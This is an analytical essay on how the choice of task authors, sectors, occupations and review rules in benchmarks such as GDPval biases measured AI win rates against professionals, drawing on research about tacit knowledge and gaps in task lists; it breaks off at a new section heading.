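# How the Choice of Task Authors Biases Measured AI Parity with Professionals

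## How AI work is compared with professional work

Several organisations now test AI systems on ordinary professional work, such as a legal memo or a budget spreadsheet. A professional writes an assignment, an AI system and a human each complete it, and somebody judges the results. The outcome is usually a single percentage, which measures something narrower than the share of a profession's work that AI can do, although it is easily mistaken for that share.

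The main example is OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Experienced professionals wrote its 1,320 assignments based on their own jobs. Professionals from the same occupations then compared AI work with human work without being told which was which.

### One task, from brief to verdict

A real task printed on Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' *GDPval* conference poster (2026) illustrates the vocabulary. The task is for a concierge, and the task author (the professional who writes a test task, usually from past work) set it at a private golf club in Hawaii. Concierges there manage reservations for the "hale club", a secondary membership that lets new or prospective members live on the property while they buy or build a house. The brief (the written request plus any attached files) calls for a standard operating procedure in PDF form that takes the concierge team through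 a reservation step by step. It has to include screenshots, look professionally branded and work both in print and on a screen. Two Word documents are attached, one with the steps and one with the screenshots.

The finished PDF is the deliverable. The poster shows two side by side, one by a human expert and one by GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model. Graders compare the AI's version with the human one, which is called the reference deliverable. In GDPval, the task writer produces the reference deliverable, as Gizmodo noted in its coverage, so the person who decides what to ask for also sets the standard the AI has to meet.

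Another professional from the same occupation then grades the work. The grader reads the brief, ranks the unlabelled deliverables and justifies the ranking in writing. The grader may judge the AI's version better than, worse than or about as good as the human professional's.

The AI's win rate is the share of comparisons, over many tasks, in which graders prefer its deliverable. Counting ties can raise this rate substantially. Suppose graders prefer the AI in 40% of comparisons, prefer the human in 40%, and call the remaining 20% ties. The two are at parity, meaning that graders favour them about equally often on the tasks tested, but the AI's win rate is 40% without ties and 60% with them. OpenAI's headline figures include ties, and the poster puts its "parity line" at 50% on the same scale, so a model can reach the line while losing more comparisons than it wins.

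Some other tests score work against a checklist. Experts list in advance what a good answer must contain, such as the correct tax figure, and a grader gives points for each item. The AI and the human each get a score, but it covers only what the experts thought to list. A grader who instead chooses the better of two PDFs can consider anything in them, including the layout, but the choice doesn't show whether both were good or both were poor.

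In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) scored 12 junior accountants for accuracy on simplified accounting tasks. Barton works for Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers and has a commercial interest in this kind of test. The average accountant scored about 37%. Claude Opus 5, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts at four of the tasks. A pairwise comparison would have shown that the AI did better, but not how weak the accountants' work was.

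### GDPval in outline

GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, with 30 tasks for each occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues chose sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, then selected the occupations within them that earn the most in total wages and are done mostly on a computer. These include software developers, lawyers, registered nurses, private detectives, film editors and concierges. Together the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. The task authors had 14 years of experience on average, and reviewers sent their drafts back for revision before accepting them.

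OpenAI released 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, as the gold subset. The human-graded results in the 2025 paper are based on these tasks. By the professionals' own estimates, the median released task takes five hours and the longest takes 100.

For the main results, the team ran each model three times on every task and had three graders judge each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. This repetition evens out differences between graders and between attempts, but the sample of work is still 220 tasks. Five tasks represent all the computer work of registered nurses, and another five represent that of concierges. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, so each occupation carries the same weight in the average, however many people work in it.

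### What O*NET is for

The team used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, to decide what work belongs to an occupation. For most occupations, it lists short task statements. For example, "Identify security system weaknesses, using penetration tests" appears under both information security engineers and penetration testers. Surveys supply ratings of how relevant, important and frequent each task is.

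O\*NET appeals to test builders mostly for practical reasons. It is public, covers the whole economy, and provides a list of tasks they did not write themselves. Builders can also match its occupations to federal wage statistics. Patwardhan and colleagues did this to value each GDPval task in dollars, multiplying the estimated hours by the occupation's median hourly wage.

The team first used O\*NET to find out which occupations are mainly digital. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labelled every O\*NET task as digital or non-digital. The team then scored each task by dividing its ratings for frequency, importance and relevance by their maximums and averaging the three results. A task with 3.5 out of 7 for frequency, 4 out of 5 for importance and 80 out of 100 for relevance would score (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.7. An occupation counted as digital if its digital tasks made up at least 60% of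 its total score, a threshold that concierges met.

The team used O\*NET again once the writing began. Task authors matched each brief to the O\*NET tasks it involved so that the team could track coverage, the share of an occupation's tasks that a test samples at all.

None of this determines what the briefs contain. A brief based on the statement about penetration tests could describe a tidy exercise with complete documentation or a difficult week on a client's undocumented network. The task author chooses which to write, and either counts as covering the statement, even though an AI system might perform very differently on the two.

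### The headline figures, 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 paper the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its deliverable better than the professional's, or as good, in 47.6% of comparisons. They preferred the human's work in the other 52.4%, so the model was below parity however the 47.6% divides between wins and ties. (Elsewhere in the same paragraph, Patwardhan and colleagues write that models matched or beat the experts "in just over half the tasks". That does not square with 47.6%, unless perhaps it counts tasks on which at least one of the models managed it.)

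That result is now out of date. By the time of the 2026 poster, the top model had reached roughly 74%, ties included. In April 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for its new model GPT-5.5 in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). The same table lists 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.5, scored slightly lower than the ordinary one, at 82.3%, which is a reason not to read much into gaps of two or three points.

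OpenAI labels these figures "wins or ties". It did not specify in the announcement whether human professionals or a model did the grading. This matters because OpenAI also has an automated grader for GDPval, which its own researchers do not consider a full substitute for experts. The rise from 47.6% to 84.9% could in principle reflect a change of judge as well as better models. Taken at face value, though, the newer figure is well past parity. The professional's work won only 15.1% of comparisons, and the model must have won more than that unless about 70% were ties.

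The April figure appears to be the latest of its kind. OpenAI launched its next generation of models in July, and *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports results on GDPval-AA v2, a version of the test that the firm Artificial Analysis runs, as Elo ratings. These ratings, also used in chess, rank competitors by their results against one another. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,747.8 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,759.6. If the ratings follow the usual chess scale, the 12-point gap means that Fable 5 would win about 52% of comparisons between the two. OpenAI's table has no rating for a human professional, so readers can't tell from it how often either model would beat one.

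OpenAI's results tables for the September launch of *GPT-6 Astra* had no separate entry for GDPval, but the company's economists still used the test in December. In *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), they found that larger gains on GDPval were associated with faster growth in business use of the newest models.

### An average over chosen tasks

A win rate of 84.9% is an average over a set of briefs, so it depends on who chose them and by what rules, as well as on the model and the graders.

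People disagree even about how to choose the industries a test should cover. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, a rival test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, call it a mistake to build a general test on shares of GDP or on O\*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the strongest models pay for themselves. Their test therefore covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, insurance and real estate. The best model scored 12% on it in early November 2026. That score is not comparable with the 84.9% figure, because the tests differ in scoring as well as in the fields they cover. But the concierge's job, which GDPval files under real estate, makes up one forty-fourth of the GDPval average, and GDPx leaves it out.

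The same problem arises within a single occupation, where it is harder to see. In a hypothetical job, 40% of the work is drafting documents from files already to hand, and the AI wins 80% of comparisons on it. The other 60% is finding out what a client needs, and there the AI wins 30%. Assuming no ties, the AI wins half the comparisons across the whole job (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%). If nine out of ten test tasks are drafting tasks, perhaps because those are easier to write up, the AI's measured win rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%. Even if every grader judged perfectly, that figure would be 25 points too high as a description of the job.

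This is selection bias, the error that arises when the tasks that get written differ systematically from the tasks that make up the job. In general, if $p_k$ is the share of the job that consists of work of kind $k$, $q_k$ is the share of test tasks of that kind, and $w_k$ is the AI's win rate on it, then

$$\text{bias} = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)\, w_k .$$

The sum is zero if the AI does equally well at every kind of work, or if the test contains each kind in the same proportion as the job does. Errors in opposite directions could also cancel, but only by luck. Equal performance everywhere seems unlikely, because Patwardhan and colleagues found win rates near parity in some occupations and low for every model in others, and there is little reason to expect the work within an occupation to be more uniform. The sum therefore depends heavily on the proportions, which come from the task writers and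 their instructions.

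## How professional work is turned into a test task

To build GDPval, OpenAI's researchers picked industries, then occupations, then people, who picked the tasks. Each stage excluded some kind of work, usually for a sensible reason, and no later stage restored it. These choices from 2025 still matter because a descendant of the test, GDPval-AA v2.1, was among the evaluations in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* in October 2026.

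### Choosing sectors and occupations

The 5% rule, applied to second-quarter 2024 figures, leaves nine sectors that together produce about 76% of US GDP. It excludes construction, transport, education, and hotels and restaurants, although these industries have plenty of desk work, such as making school timetables and estimating building costs. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that their data budget was too small to cover every industry.

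Patwardhan and colleagues then ranked the occupations within each sector by total wages and chose the top five. Total wages depend on the number of workers as well as their pay, so a large occupation can outrank a better-paid one. Many occupations exist in several sectors, so the team assigned each to the sector that employs the most of its workers. The table adds up the wages the team lists for the chosen occupations.

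| Sector | Share of GDP | Total wages of chosen occupations | Smallest of them by total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate and leasing | 13.8% | $62bn | Concierges, $1.8bn |
| Government | 11.3% | $118bn | Recreation workers, $11.5bn |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | $199bn | Mechanical engineers, $31.6bn |
| Professional and technical services | 8.1% | $741bn | Project management specialists, $108.8bn |
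| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | $586bn | Medical secretaries, $37.9bn |
| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | $407bn | Financial and investment analysts, $39.7bn |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | $583bn | Private detectives, $2.4bn |
| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | $259bn | Order clerks, $3.9bn |
| Information | 5.4% | $36bn | Film and video editors, $2.4bn |

Because occupations are ranked separately within each sector, the total wages needed to qualify vary by a factor of 60. Concierges qualified with $1.8 billion, while an occupation earning $100 billion would not have qualified in professional services. The ten occupations from real estate and information earn about 3% of the wages in the table but supply 23% of the tasks.

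Retail contributed only four occupations, presumably because no fifth occupation was digital enough. Cashiers and shop assistants are absent. Private detectives are included because, according to federal data, retail employs more of them than any other sector does.

Filing each occupation under a sector also affected who could write the tasks, since authors needed experience in both the occupation and the sector. General and operations managers, the largest occupation in the test by total wages, are filed under retail. As the rule is worded, someone who had only run a factory would not qualify to write their tasks. Customer service representatives are filed under finance and insurance, so someone who had only worked in an airline's call centre would not qualify either.

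### What counted as digital

The 60% rule also let in jobs that are not done mainly at a screen, because GPT-4o had only two labels for tasks, "primarily manual/physical" and "primarily digital/knowledge work". Conversation is not manual labour, so GPT-4o tends to label it digital. Registered nurses' work comes out as 81% digital and lawyers' work as 100%, which means that GPT-4o labelled every task O\*NET lists for lawyers as digital, including court appearances.

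Patwardhan and colleagues print the full calculation for one occupation, counter and rental clerks, who hire out things like cars and tools. GPT-4o labelled 10 of their 16 tasks digital, for a score of 63.9%. Five of those ten consist mainly of talking to customers: explaining fees, describing the rental items, advising on their use and care, answering the telephone and recommending products. Without these five, the score would be 32%. The labels also aren't very consistent. GPT-4o counted advising customers on the use of merchandise as digital, but not greeting them and discussing what they want to rent. If it had labelled the advice task non-digital too, the clerks would have scored 57.3% and dropped out of GDPval.

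The team checked its measure against an established classification of work by the economists Acemoglu and Autor. Occupations with more digital tasks also had more non-routine cognitive work, a category that includes dealing with people as well as analysis, so the measure does pick out something like knowledge work. But the team then excluded communication between people from the test tasks, which means GDPval leaves out a rental clerk's conversations even though they help the job qualify.

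### Who wrote the tasks

Task authors needed at least four years' full-time experience, fluent English, and a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They then had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants passed this screening. Patwardhan and colleagues name nearly 60 former employers, including Goldman Sachs, Boeing, the US Department of Justice and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, as well as Kmart and Budget Rent a Car. Almost all are large organisations, but such a list is partly advertising, and the team says the experts came from companies of different sizes.

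The job as these people know it is probably better documented than the average version. Large organisations have templates, written procedures and specialised departments, so more of the work starts with a request and ends with a file. In a two-person accounting practice, the accountant also chases clients for receipts and may never write any of that down. People with management experience have practice writing assignments for others, which helps them write briefs but may also shape what they think of as a task. The promotion requirement is especially odd for order clerks and concierges, since it may select people who did well enough to be promoted out of those jobs.

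Little of this can be checked against the workforce because the team recorded only the experts' region and work experience. Most of the experts lived in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. It is also unclear whether using such experts as task authors raises or lowers AI's score. Their tasks may suit AI better than typical work in the job does, but they also produced the reference deliverables, and a strong professional's work is harder to beat than an average one's.

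The number of authors also matters. Each occupation had at least five professionals. With exactly five, each would have written six of the 30 tasks on average, so one person's niche could account for a fifth of them. A niche can be as specific as the Hawaiian golf club in the concierge task.

### Pay and incentives

OpenAI paid GDPval's contributors at least $40 an hour, with rates depending on occupation, experience and region. Patwardhan and colleagues state that pay was "not contingent on model outcomes", so an author earned nothing extra for a task that AI failed. Some contributors received bonuses meant to increase throughput, subject to quality checks, and staff monitored how long contributors spent on their work.

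A bonus for output gives task authors a reason to prefer material that is easy to turn into a brief, which hourly pay alone does not. A finished report with its source files in one folder takes far less time to convert than a negotiation conducted through dozens of emails and in-person meetings. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the bonuses as occasional, so the effect may be small.

Paying only for accepted tasks would strengthen this effect, because authors would earn nothing for rejected drafts. Patwardhan and colleagues describe no such arrangement, but each new author had to write a practice task, with feedback from an experienced reviewer, and get that reviewer's approval before contributing to the real set, so authors learned early what reviewers liked.

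Some experts who work for AI developers look instead for tasks that the models cannot do. In *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, Palazzolo describes a linguistics expert who did this to help train OpenAI's o3 model. He found three or four such tasks a week at first, but only one or two once he was working with GPT-5. If test authors chose tasks this way, the test would consist of the model's failures, and its score would be low however well AI did the rest of the job. GDPval's figures should be free of that distortion, which is one reason not to compare them with scores from tests whose authors set out to defeat the models.

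The wider market gives some idea of who takes such work. Fortune (2026) found postings on Mercor's careers page that ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and Mercor puts the average above $95. Handshake, another recruiter, advertises by occupation, and one of its notices offers agents of performers and athletes temporary hourly work judging AI output in their field. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the people who train AI include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a side gig, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. GDPval's four-year rule would exclude most of the recent graduates. Many of the others have time to spare, whereas a professional with a full client list and a high hourly rate has little reason to join them. OpenAI was recruiting from the same kind of market, though none of this evidence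 describes GDPval's own task authors directly.

### From a past job to a brief

GDPval's task authors chose a piece of past work first and added the O\*NET labels afterwards, so the labels recorded which work the tasks covered but had little effect on that coverage.

WIRED's *OpenAI Is Asking Contractors to Upload Work From Past Jobs*, published in January 2026, describes a later round of collection in which OpenAI wanted contractors to turn long or complex work from current or previous jobs into tasks. They were to upload the original request and the actual file they had produced, though they could also submit fabricated examples. They had to remove confidential and personal information themselves. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that OpenAI supplied a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help with this.

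Work qualifies only if it left behind both a request and a file, unless the task author makes an example up. A phone call that kept a client from leaving usually left neither. Mercor's approach seems to have a similar limit. Business Report's *How today’s AI trainers could be tomorrow’s displaced workers* describes Mercor's experts as breaking their jobs down into step-by-step tasks, which is easier for some parts of a job than for others.

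In GDPval, OpenAI's models next screened the draft and flagged tasks that did not fit the occupation, did not mainly involve a computer, had no files attached, or looked too simple, for example about five minutes' work. Task authors could overrule the flags. Still, the screen discourages quick tasks, which make up a large part of many professional jobs, such as replying to a colleague, checking a figure, or deciding whether something needs attention. The shortest task in the full set takes 15 minutes, and the median task takes four hours.

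This omission might even lower AI's measured parity with professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. But that trend may not hold for five-minute tasks, since a professional can often answer that quickly only because they already know the client.

### The rule about supplied context

Every task then went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked that it met the project's requirements. A reviewer from the occupation judged whether it was representative and confirmed that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the context provided. A third expert went back and forth with the author until the task met the team's standard.

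Requiring that a colleague could complete the task is sensible. Otherwise, a model might fail because the files lacked a necessary fact, and a grader from another firm could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. But the requirement also has a drawback, which an ordinary accounting task illustrates.

Suppose an accountant closes the monthly books for a client she has had for eight years. She knows that the owner puts family holidays on the company card every August, and that the bookkeeper records a van lease under repairs. A stranger working from the ledger could easily miss both. To turn this job into a test task, she can write the two facts into the brief, but the task then tests whether someone can apply them, not whether they would have noticed them. Or she can use a different client whose books are clean. The reviewer can approve either version, but both have lost the job's local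 context, meaning the facts about a particular client, firm or history that a worker must find out or already know.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever a reviewer asks the author to clarify something. The author adds a sentence, which makes the brief a better test item but leaves the worker with one less thing to find out. This happens even if nobody intends any bias, because strangers are asked to do the work and other strangers to judge it.

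The finished tasks are consistent with this. About a third of them require no reference file, so the written request must contain everything specific to the job. In the gold subset, the median task has one reference file and the mean is 1.9. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a tax test from a company that supplies training data, has 1,789 files for 50 simulated client cases, or about 36 each, with conflicting records and incomplete instructions. Most of the tidiness in GDPval therefore looks like a choice about what to ask task authors for, rather than a necessary feature of testing professional work.

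### What OpenAI ruled out

GDPval excludes manual work. Patwardhan and colleagues write that it also excludes tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge (skill that a person can use but cannot fully put into words), proprietary software, communication between individuals, or access to personally identifiable information. Task authors replaced real personal details with realistic fictional ones, so a brief can include an invented patient. An author who cannot disguise a case convincingly has to leave it out.

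For registered nurses, these exclusions remove a great deal. Patient records are personal data, and hospitals usually keep them in proprietary software. Handovers and conversations with families are communication. Noticing that a patient looks worse than the chart suggests is close to a textbook case of tacit knowledge. Much of what remains is documents. One nurse, with more than 18 years' experience, whom the team quotes in support of its tasks, praised them for requiring "a keen ear for the physician's words", clinical accuracy and professional formatting. The nurse did not mention patients. (That is one remark, and it may refer to the medical secretaries' tasks.)

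A test task for lawyers can include drafting a contract from a set of facts, but it leaves out negotiating the contract and meeting the client to learn those facts. A test task for software developers probably leaves out less, since more of their job already consists of files.

The GDPval team acknowledges these limits and hopes to relax them in later versions. Until then, the selection bias in the score is hard to estimate, let alone correct, because its size depends on how well AI does the excluded work, and GDPval has no results on that work.

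### Do the experts' ratings settle the matter?

The case for GDPval's tasks is that they came from actual work products and that other professionals recognised them. Occupational experts rated how representative each task was on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.50 for the gold subset and 4.43 for the full set, with a median of 5 for both. Disguised exam questions would be unlikely to score this high. A technology lawyer who looked at the legal tasks said they included "ambiguous fact patterns" and business goals alongside the legal ones, which suggests that not every brief reads like an exercise.

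However, the raters scored each task separately and were not asked whether the tasks together resembled the job. In the hypothetical job described earlier, where the test had too much drafting, every drafting task could be typical of the job and deserve a 5. The average rating would then be perfect, but the win rate would still be 25 points too high.

The reviewers were not very independent either. OpenAI's researchers read the early submissions, promoted authors who consistently wrote good tasks to reviewer, and trained the best reviewers to find and mentor more. Most reviewers were therefore authors who had earned the role by writing the kind of task the researchers wanted. This is a reasonable way to maintain quality, but it is unlikely to reveal a blind spot shared by the whole pool.

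Patwardhan and colleagues do not specify whether the reviewers also supplied the ratings. Even if other people did, the tasks had already passed a review for representativeness, often after revision, so a high average rating is roughly what we should expect. The raters did give some low scores, with at least one task in the gold subset scoring 2 and at least one in the full set scoring 1, but they could rate only work that someone had submitted.

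A better check would be to ask professionals who had no part in the test to log their work for two weeks, and then measure what share of those hours resembles any of the 30 tasks for their occupation. An easier check would be to show such professionals all 30 tasks and ask what is missing. The GDPval team reports neither, and does not say how many drafts reviewers rejected.

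## What experts leave out when they describe their work

Task authors can submit only the work they think of, and can include in a brief only what they can put into words. Both limits probably skew tasks toward the explicit part of a job, which has stated rules and visible steps. Most of the evidence for this comes from surgeons and from research on job descriptions, not from people who write tests for AI.

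### Tacit knowledge and automation

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a familiar face among a million others but usually can't explain how. In an earlier book, he described how cyclists keep their balance by steering into a fall, along a curve that depends on their speed and lean. Hardly any cyclist knows that rule, and memorising it doesn't teach anyone to ride. Polanyi therefore saw tacit knowledge as more than rules that nobody has written down yet.

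The economist David Autor applied this idea to automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). A programmer who wants conventional software to do a task has to spell out every step, which is impossible when people can't state the steps. The steps of bookkeeping and repetitive assembly can be spelled out, and computers took over much of that work. Autor argued that the difficulty of stating the steps protected high-paid professional work that needs judgement and persuasion, as well as low-paid work such as cooking and cleaning, which needs eyesight and constant small adjustments.

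Autor also described how machine learning can get around this obstacle by inferring a pattern from examples, without anybody stating the rule. Large language models have since made a lot of progress this way. In 2003, Autor and two co-authors listed legal writing among the non-routine tasks that computers would help people with rather than take over, and GDPval now tests AI on lawyers' drafting. Polanyi's paradox is therefore a poor guide to what current AI can't do, but it still applies to the people who have to describe their work for a test.

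### Counting the steps that surgeons omit

Trainee surgeons learn largely from what experienced surgeons tell them, so several researchers have counted what experienced surgeons leave out. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy to a junior resident. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and afterwards asked each one to describe the procedure again and add anything missing.

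The team then used cognitive task analysis, a structured interview in which an analyst takes an expert back through a task and asks about each step and decision. They compiled two lists from these interviews, one of 26 essential steps and one of decisions, such as judging how hard to push without causing harm. The table shows how much of each list the surgeons had covered while teaching.

| Surgeon | Steps: what to do | Steps: how to do it | Decisions |
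|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

(Sullivan and colleagues give the number of decisions as 14 in one place and 16 in another. Their printed list has 16, which also fits the percentages better, since a quarter of 14 is not a whole number.)

All three surgeons were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers think they left out steps because practice makes a skill automatic, so that experts lose conscious access to the steps. If so, the long experience that qualifies someone to write a test task also makes them worse at describing the work.

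*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) covers an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Three experts who taught it left out 51% of the actions on average, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. Structured questioning raised the share of steps they described from 44% to 66%. Some of the remaining third may reflect disagreement rather than forgetting, because the full list drew on interviews with three other surgeons, who may work differently.

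*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) examined a third procedure, inserting a temporary tube into the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons describing it unaided omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Five of the ten surgeons had visual aids and instruments in front of them, which improved their descriptions of the steps. Only one surgeon had the structured interview, so the comparison is weak evidence that interviews work better. The omissions do, however, match those in the other two studies.

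These samples are tiny, and the studies share some researchers. The researchers could also count a step as omitted only if some surgeon had stated it in an interview. The studies therefore measure what experts don't say unprompted, and miss skills like riding Polanyi's bicycle, which experts couldn't put into words however they were questioned. The true share of unstated skill could be higher than these figures.

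The omitted steps seem to matter. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, randomly assigned 26 medical students and residents to learn the airway operation either in the usual way or with materials based on structured interviews with surgeons. Surgeons who didn't know each learner's group then graded them as they operated on a model. The learners with the interview-based materials averaged 17.75 out of 19, and the others 15.14. The real benefit may be smaller, because the scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the teaching materials, and the higher-scoring group's instructor was one of the surgeons interviewed.

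Unlike surgery, most office work isn't manual. The closest evidence on office work comes from *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is* (Feldon, 2010). Feldon had psychology researchers with different levels of expertise design a simulated experiment and analyse its data, then compared their explanations with what they had done. The explanations were largely inaccurate, and errors were more frequent where the thinking was more abstract, such as when researchers were assessing a situation. That kind of thinking is common in professional work.

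### Why a task author may not need to explain

None of these researchers studied people writing tests for AI, and their results may well not carry over. The surgeons had to explain how to do the work, whereas a GDPval author only has to say what to produce and supply a finished example, the reference deliverable. That deliverable can contain skill its author could not describe. A property lawyer may not know why she puts one clause before another, but her lease will have the clauses in that order.

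An advantage of comparing whole documents is that the grader doesn't have to describe that skill either. Another property lawyer may see at once which of two leases is better without being able to say why. GDPval does ask graders to justify their rankings in writing, which might weaken this advantage by drawing them towards faults that are easy to name, such as a wrong figure.

Tests that score work against a checklist are more exposed to this problem, because experts writing a checklist are doing nearly what the surgeons did. If they leave out half of the important decisions, an AI system can get full marks without making those decisions well. Structured interviews would help, but they are slow. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that capturing one hour of focused expertise takes 30 to 35 hours of effort. At that rate, the median GDPval task, which takes a professional four hours,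 would need at least 120 hours.

The objection is less convincing for the decisions the lawyer makes before she starts drafting. Suppose a client complains about a tenant, and the lawyer decides that an amended lease will solve the problem, that a phone call won't, and that two of the forty documents on file matter. If she later turns this job into a test task, she asks for an amended lease in the brief and attaches the two documents, so the AI starts with those decisions already made.

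Most of what is known directly about test authors is the rules they worked under. OpenAI's rules for GDPval barred tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, so some of this work is missing by design. But authors can follow that rule only if they notice when they are relying on tacit knowledge, and the evidence from surgeons suggests that experts often don't. Some tasks that need a lot of it have probably been included anyway, which makes GDPval a better test than its rules imply. Nobody appears to have measured how many, for instance by interviewing task authors about a sample of their briefs.

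### Gaps in lists of tasks

A task that never occurs to the author can't be in the test. Employers and governments have long faced a version of this problem in job analysis, the systematic description of what a job involves. *Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis* (Morgeson and Campion, 1997) lists 16 possible sources of error. For instance, people may go along with the group, describe their job so as to look good, answer carelessly, or simplify because they have too much information to keep in mind. The list is drawn largely from general research in psychology, so it is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it does.

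The wish to look good seems especially likely to affect test authors. A lawyer who wants to show what her profession can do is more likely to submit a difficult contract than an afternoon spent chasing signatures. That would bias the test towards impressive work, which isn't necessarily easy for AI.

O\*NET also relies partly on what people remember without prompting. Klein, Pontikes and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O\*NET System*, explain that O\*NET staff collect "write-in" tasks from workers and occupational experts when deciding whether to add new tasks. Researchers who list their own field's work face the same difficulty. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in AI research, based on published work and brainstorming, and asks readers to point out missing ones.

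The best recent measure of such gaps is *TaskNet* (2026) by Wang, Haupt and colleagues, a working paper issued by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab in October and the National Bureau of Economic Research in November. According to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026), the team interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and condensed their 2,726 task reports into 202 statements, which another 318 workers rated for relevance and importance. Of these statements, 79 had no counterpart in O\*NET and 58 refined an existing entry.

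O\*NET's analysts accepted all 202 statements, but Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* that this does not mean they have added them to the public database. The analysts may not have been entirely independent judges, since Phil Lewis, one of TaskNet's six authors, is listed on the report by Klein and colleagues as a member of O\*NET's development centre.

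The count of 79 missing tasks probably overstates the gap. The team also checked both lists against reports from workers whose interviews were not used to build TaskNet. O\*NET covered 79% of the tasks those workers reported, and TaskNet covered 89%. For the activities in employers' job advertisements, the difference was only 2.3 points, with O\*NET covering 70.2% and TaskNet 72.5%. The advertisements may be the fairer comparison, because TaskNet is built from workers' reports and so has an advantage in predicting what other workers report, although advertisements also leave things out.

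The interviews also missed things. TaskNet matched 75% of the 118 tasks O\*NET lists for the six occupations, leaving about 30 unmatched. Some of these may be out of date, and others may be duties that workers perform but didn't think to mention, even with an average of 22 interviews per occupation. GDPval had at least five professionals per occupation, whose job was to produce good test tasks rather than to describe everything they did.

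According to a Mercor research post cited by EconoTimes, the spread of AI created or reshaped five of the missing tasks. The examples are designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated legal material. These five are a small part of the 137 new or refined statements, so most of the gap must have other causes, such as older changes in the jobs or duties that nobody had written down.

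Wang and colleagues then used the longer lists to recalculate each occupation's AI exposure, an estimate of how far AI could affect its tasks. Exposure rose for some occupations and fell for others. For example, if O\*NET lists 20 tasks for an occupation and AI could affect 10 of them, exposure is 50%. If interviews add 13 tasks, roughly TaskNet's average per occupation, and AI could affect 3 of those, exposure falls to 13 out of 33, or 39%. If AI could affect 10 of the added tasks, exposure rises to 20 out of 33, or 61%.

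This casts doubt on the assumption that experts forget mainly the work AI is bad at. TaskNet measures exposure rather than performance, so it can't show how the missing tasks would change a win rate. But it does suggest that incomplete task lists can bias the rate in either direction, and that the effect may differ by occupation.

### Tacit knowledge and local context

Tacit knowledge is easy to confuse with local context, but the two have different consequences for AI. An accountant who knows that her client's bookkeeper records a van lease under repairs has local context. She could explain it in one sentence, but an AI system could not learn it from general training, because it is true of one client and appears only in that client's records or in somebody's memory. The system would need access to the records or permission to ask someone who knows.

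An accountant's sense that a set of accounts looks wrong is tacit, so she may struggle to explain it. But thousands of other accountants share it, and it has left traces in their corrections and reports. A model trained on enough of these documents may have picked it up without anyone stating a rule, as Autor thought possible. This depends on the traces existing, and a nurse's sense that a patient is getting worse probably leaves fewer of them in text.

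The job often calls for both general skill and local knowledge. An experienced accountant who takes over the client won't know about the van lease, but she may have the general skill to notice that the repair bill is oddly the same every month and ask someone who knows the client. If the brief already includes the answer, the task no longer tests that skill either, which may be the more serious loss.

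Some tests require models to gather the context they need. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, turned regular work at their own research organisation into tasks of this kind, and the best models scored 65% on average. That score reflects both how hard the context is to find and how hard the work itself is. Experimenters can separate the two by giving a model the same task with and without the relevant facts.

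The distinction also affects how a gap in a test will matter as models improve. If the missing work is hard because it is tacit, better models may learn to do it, and a test that leaves it out won't measure the improvement. If it is hard because it requires local context, the result depends on what information the employer gives the model. The same model could handle the van lease correctly with three years of ledgers and get it wrong with only this month's.

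## Which work the tests cover and how that shifts the score

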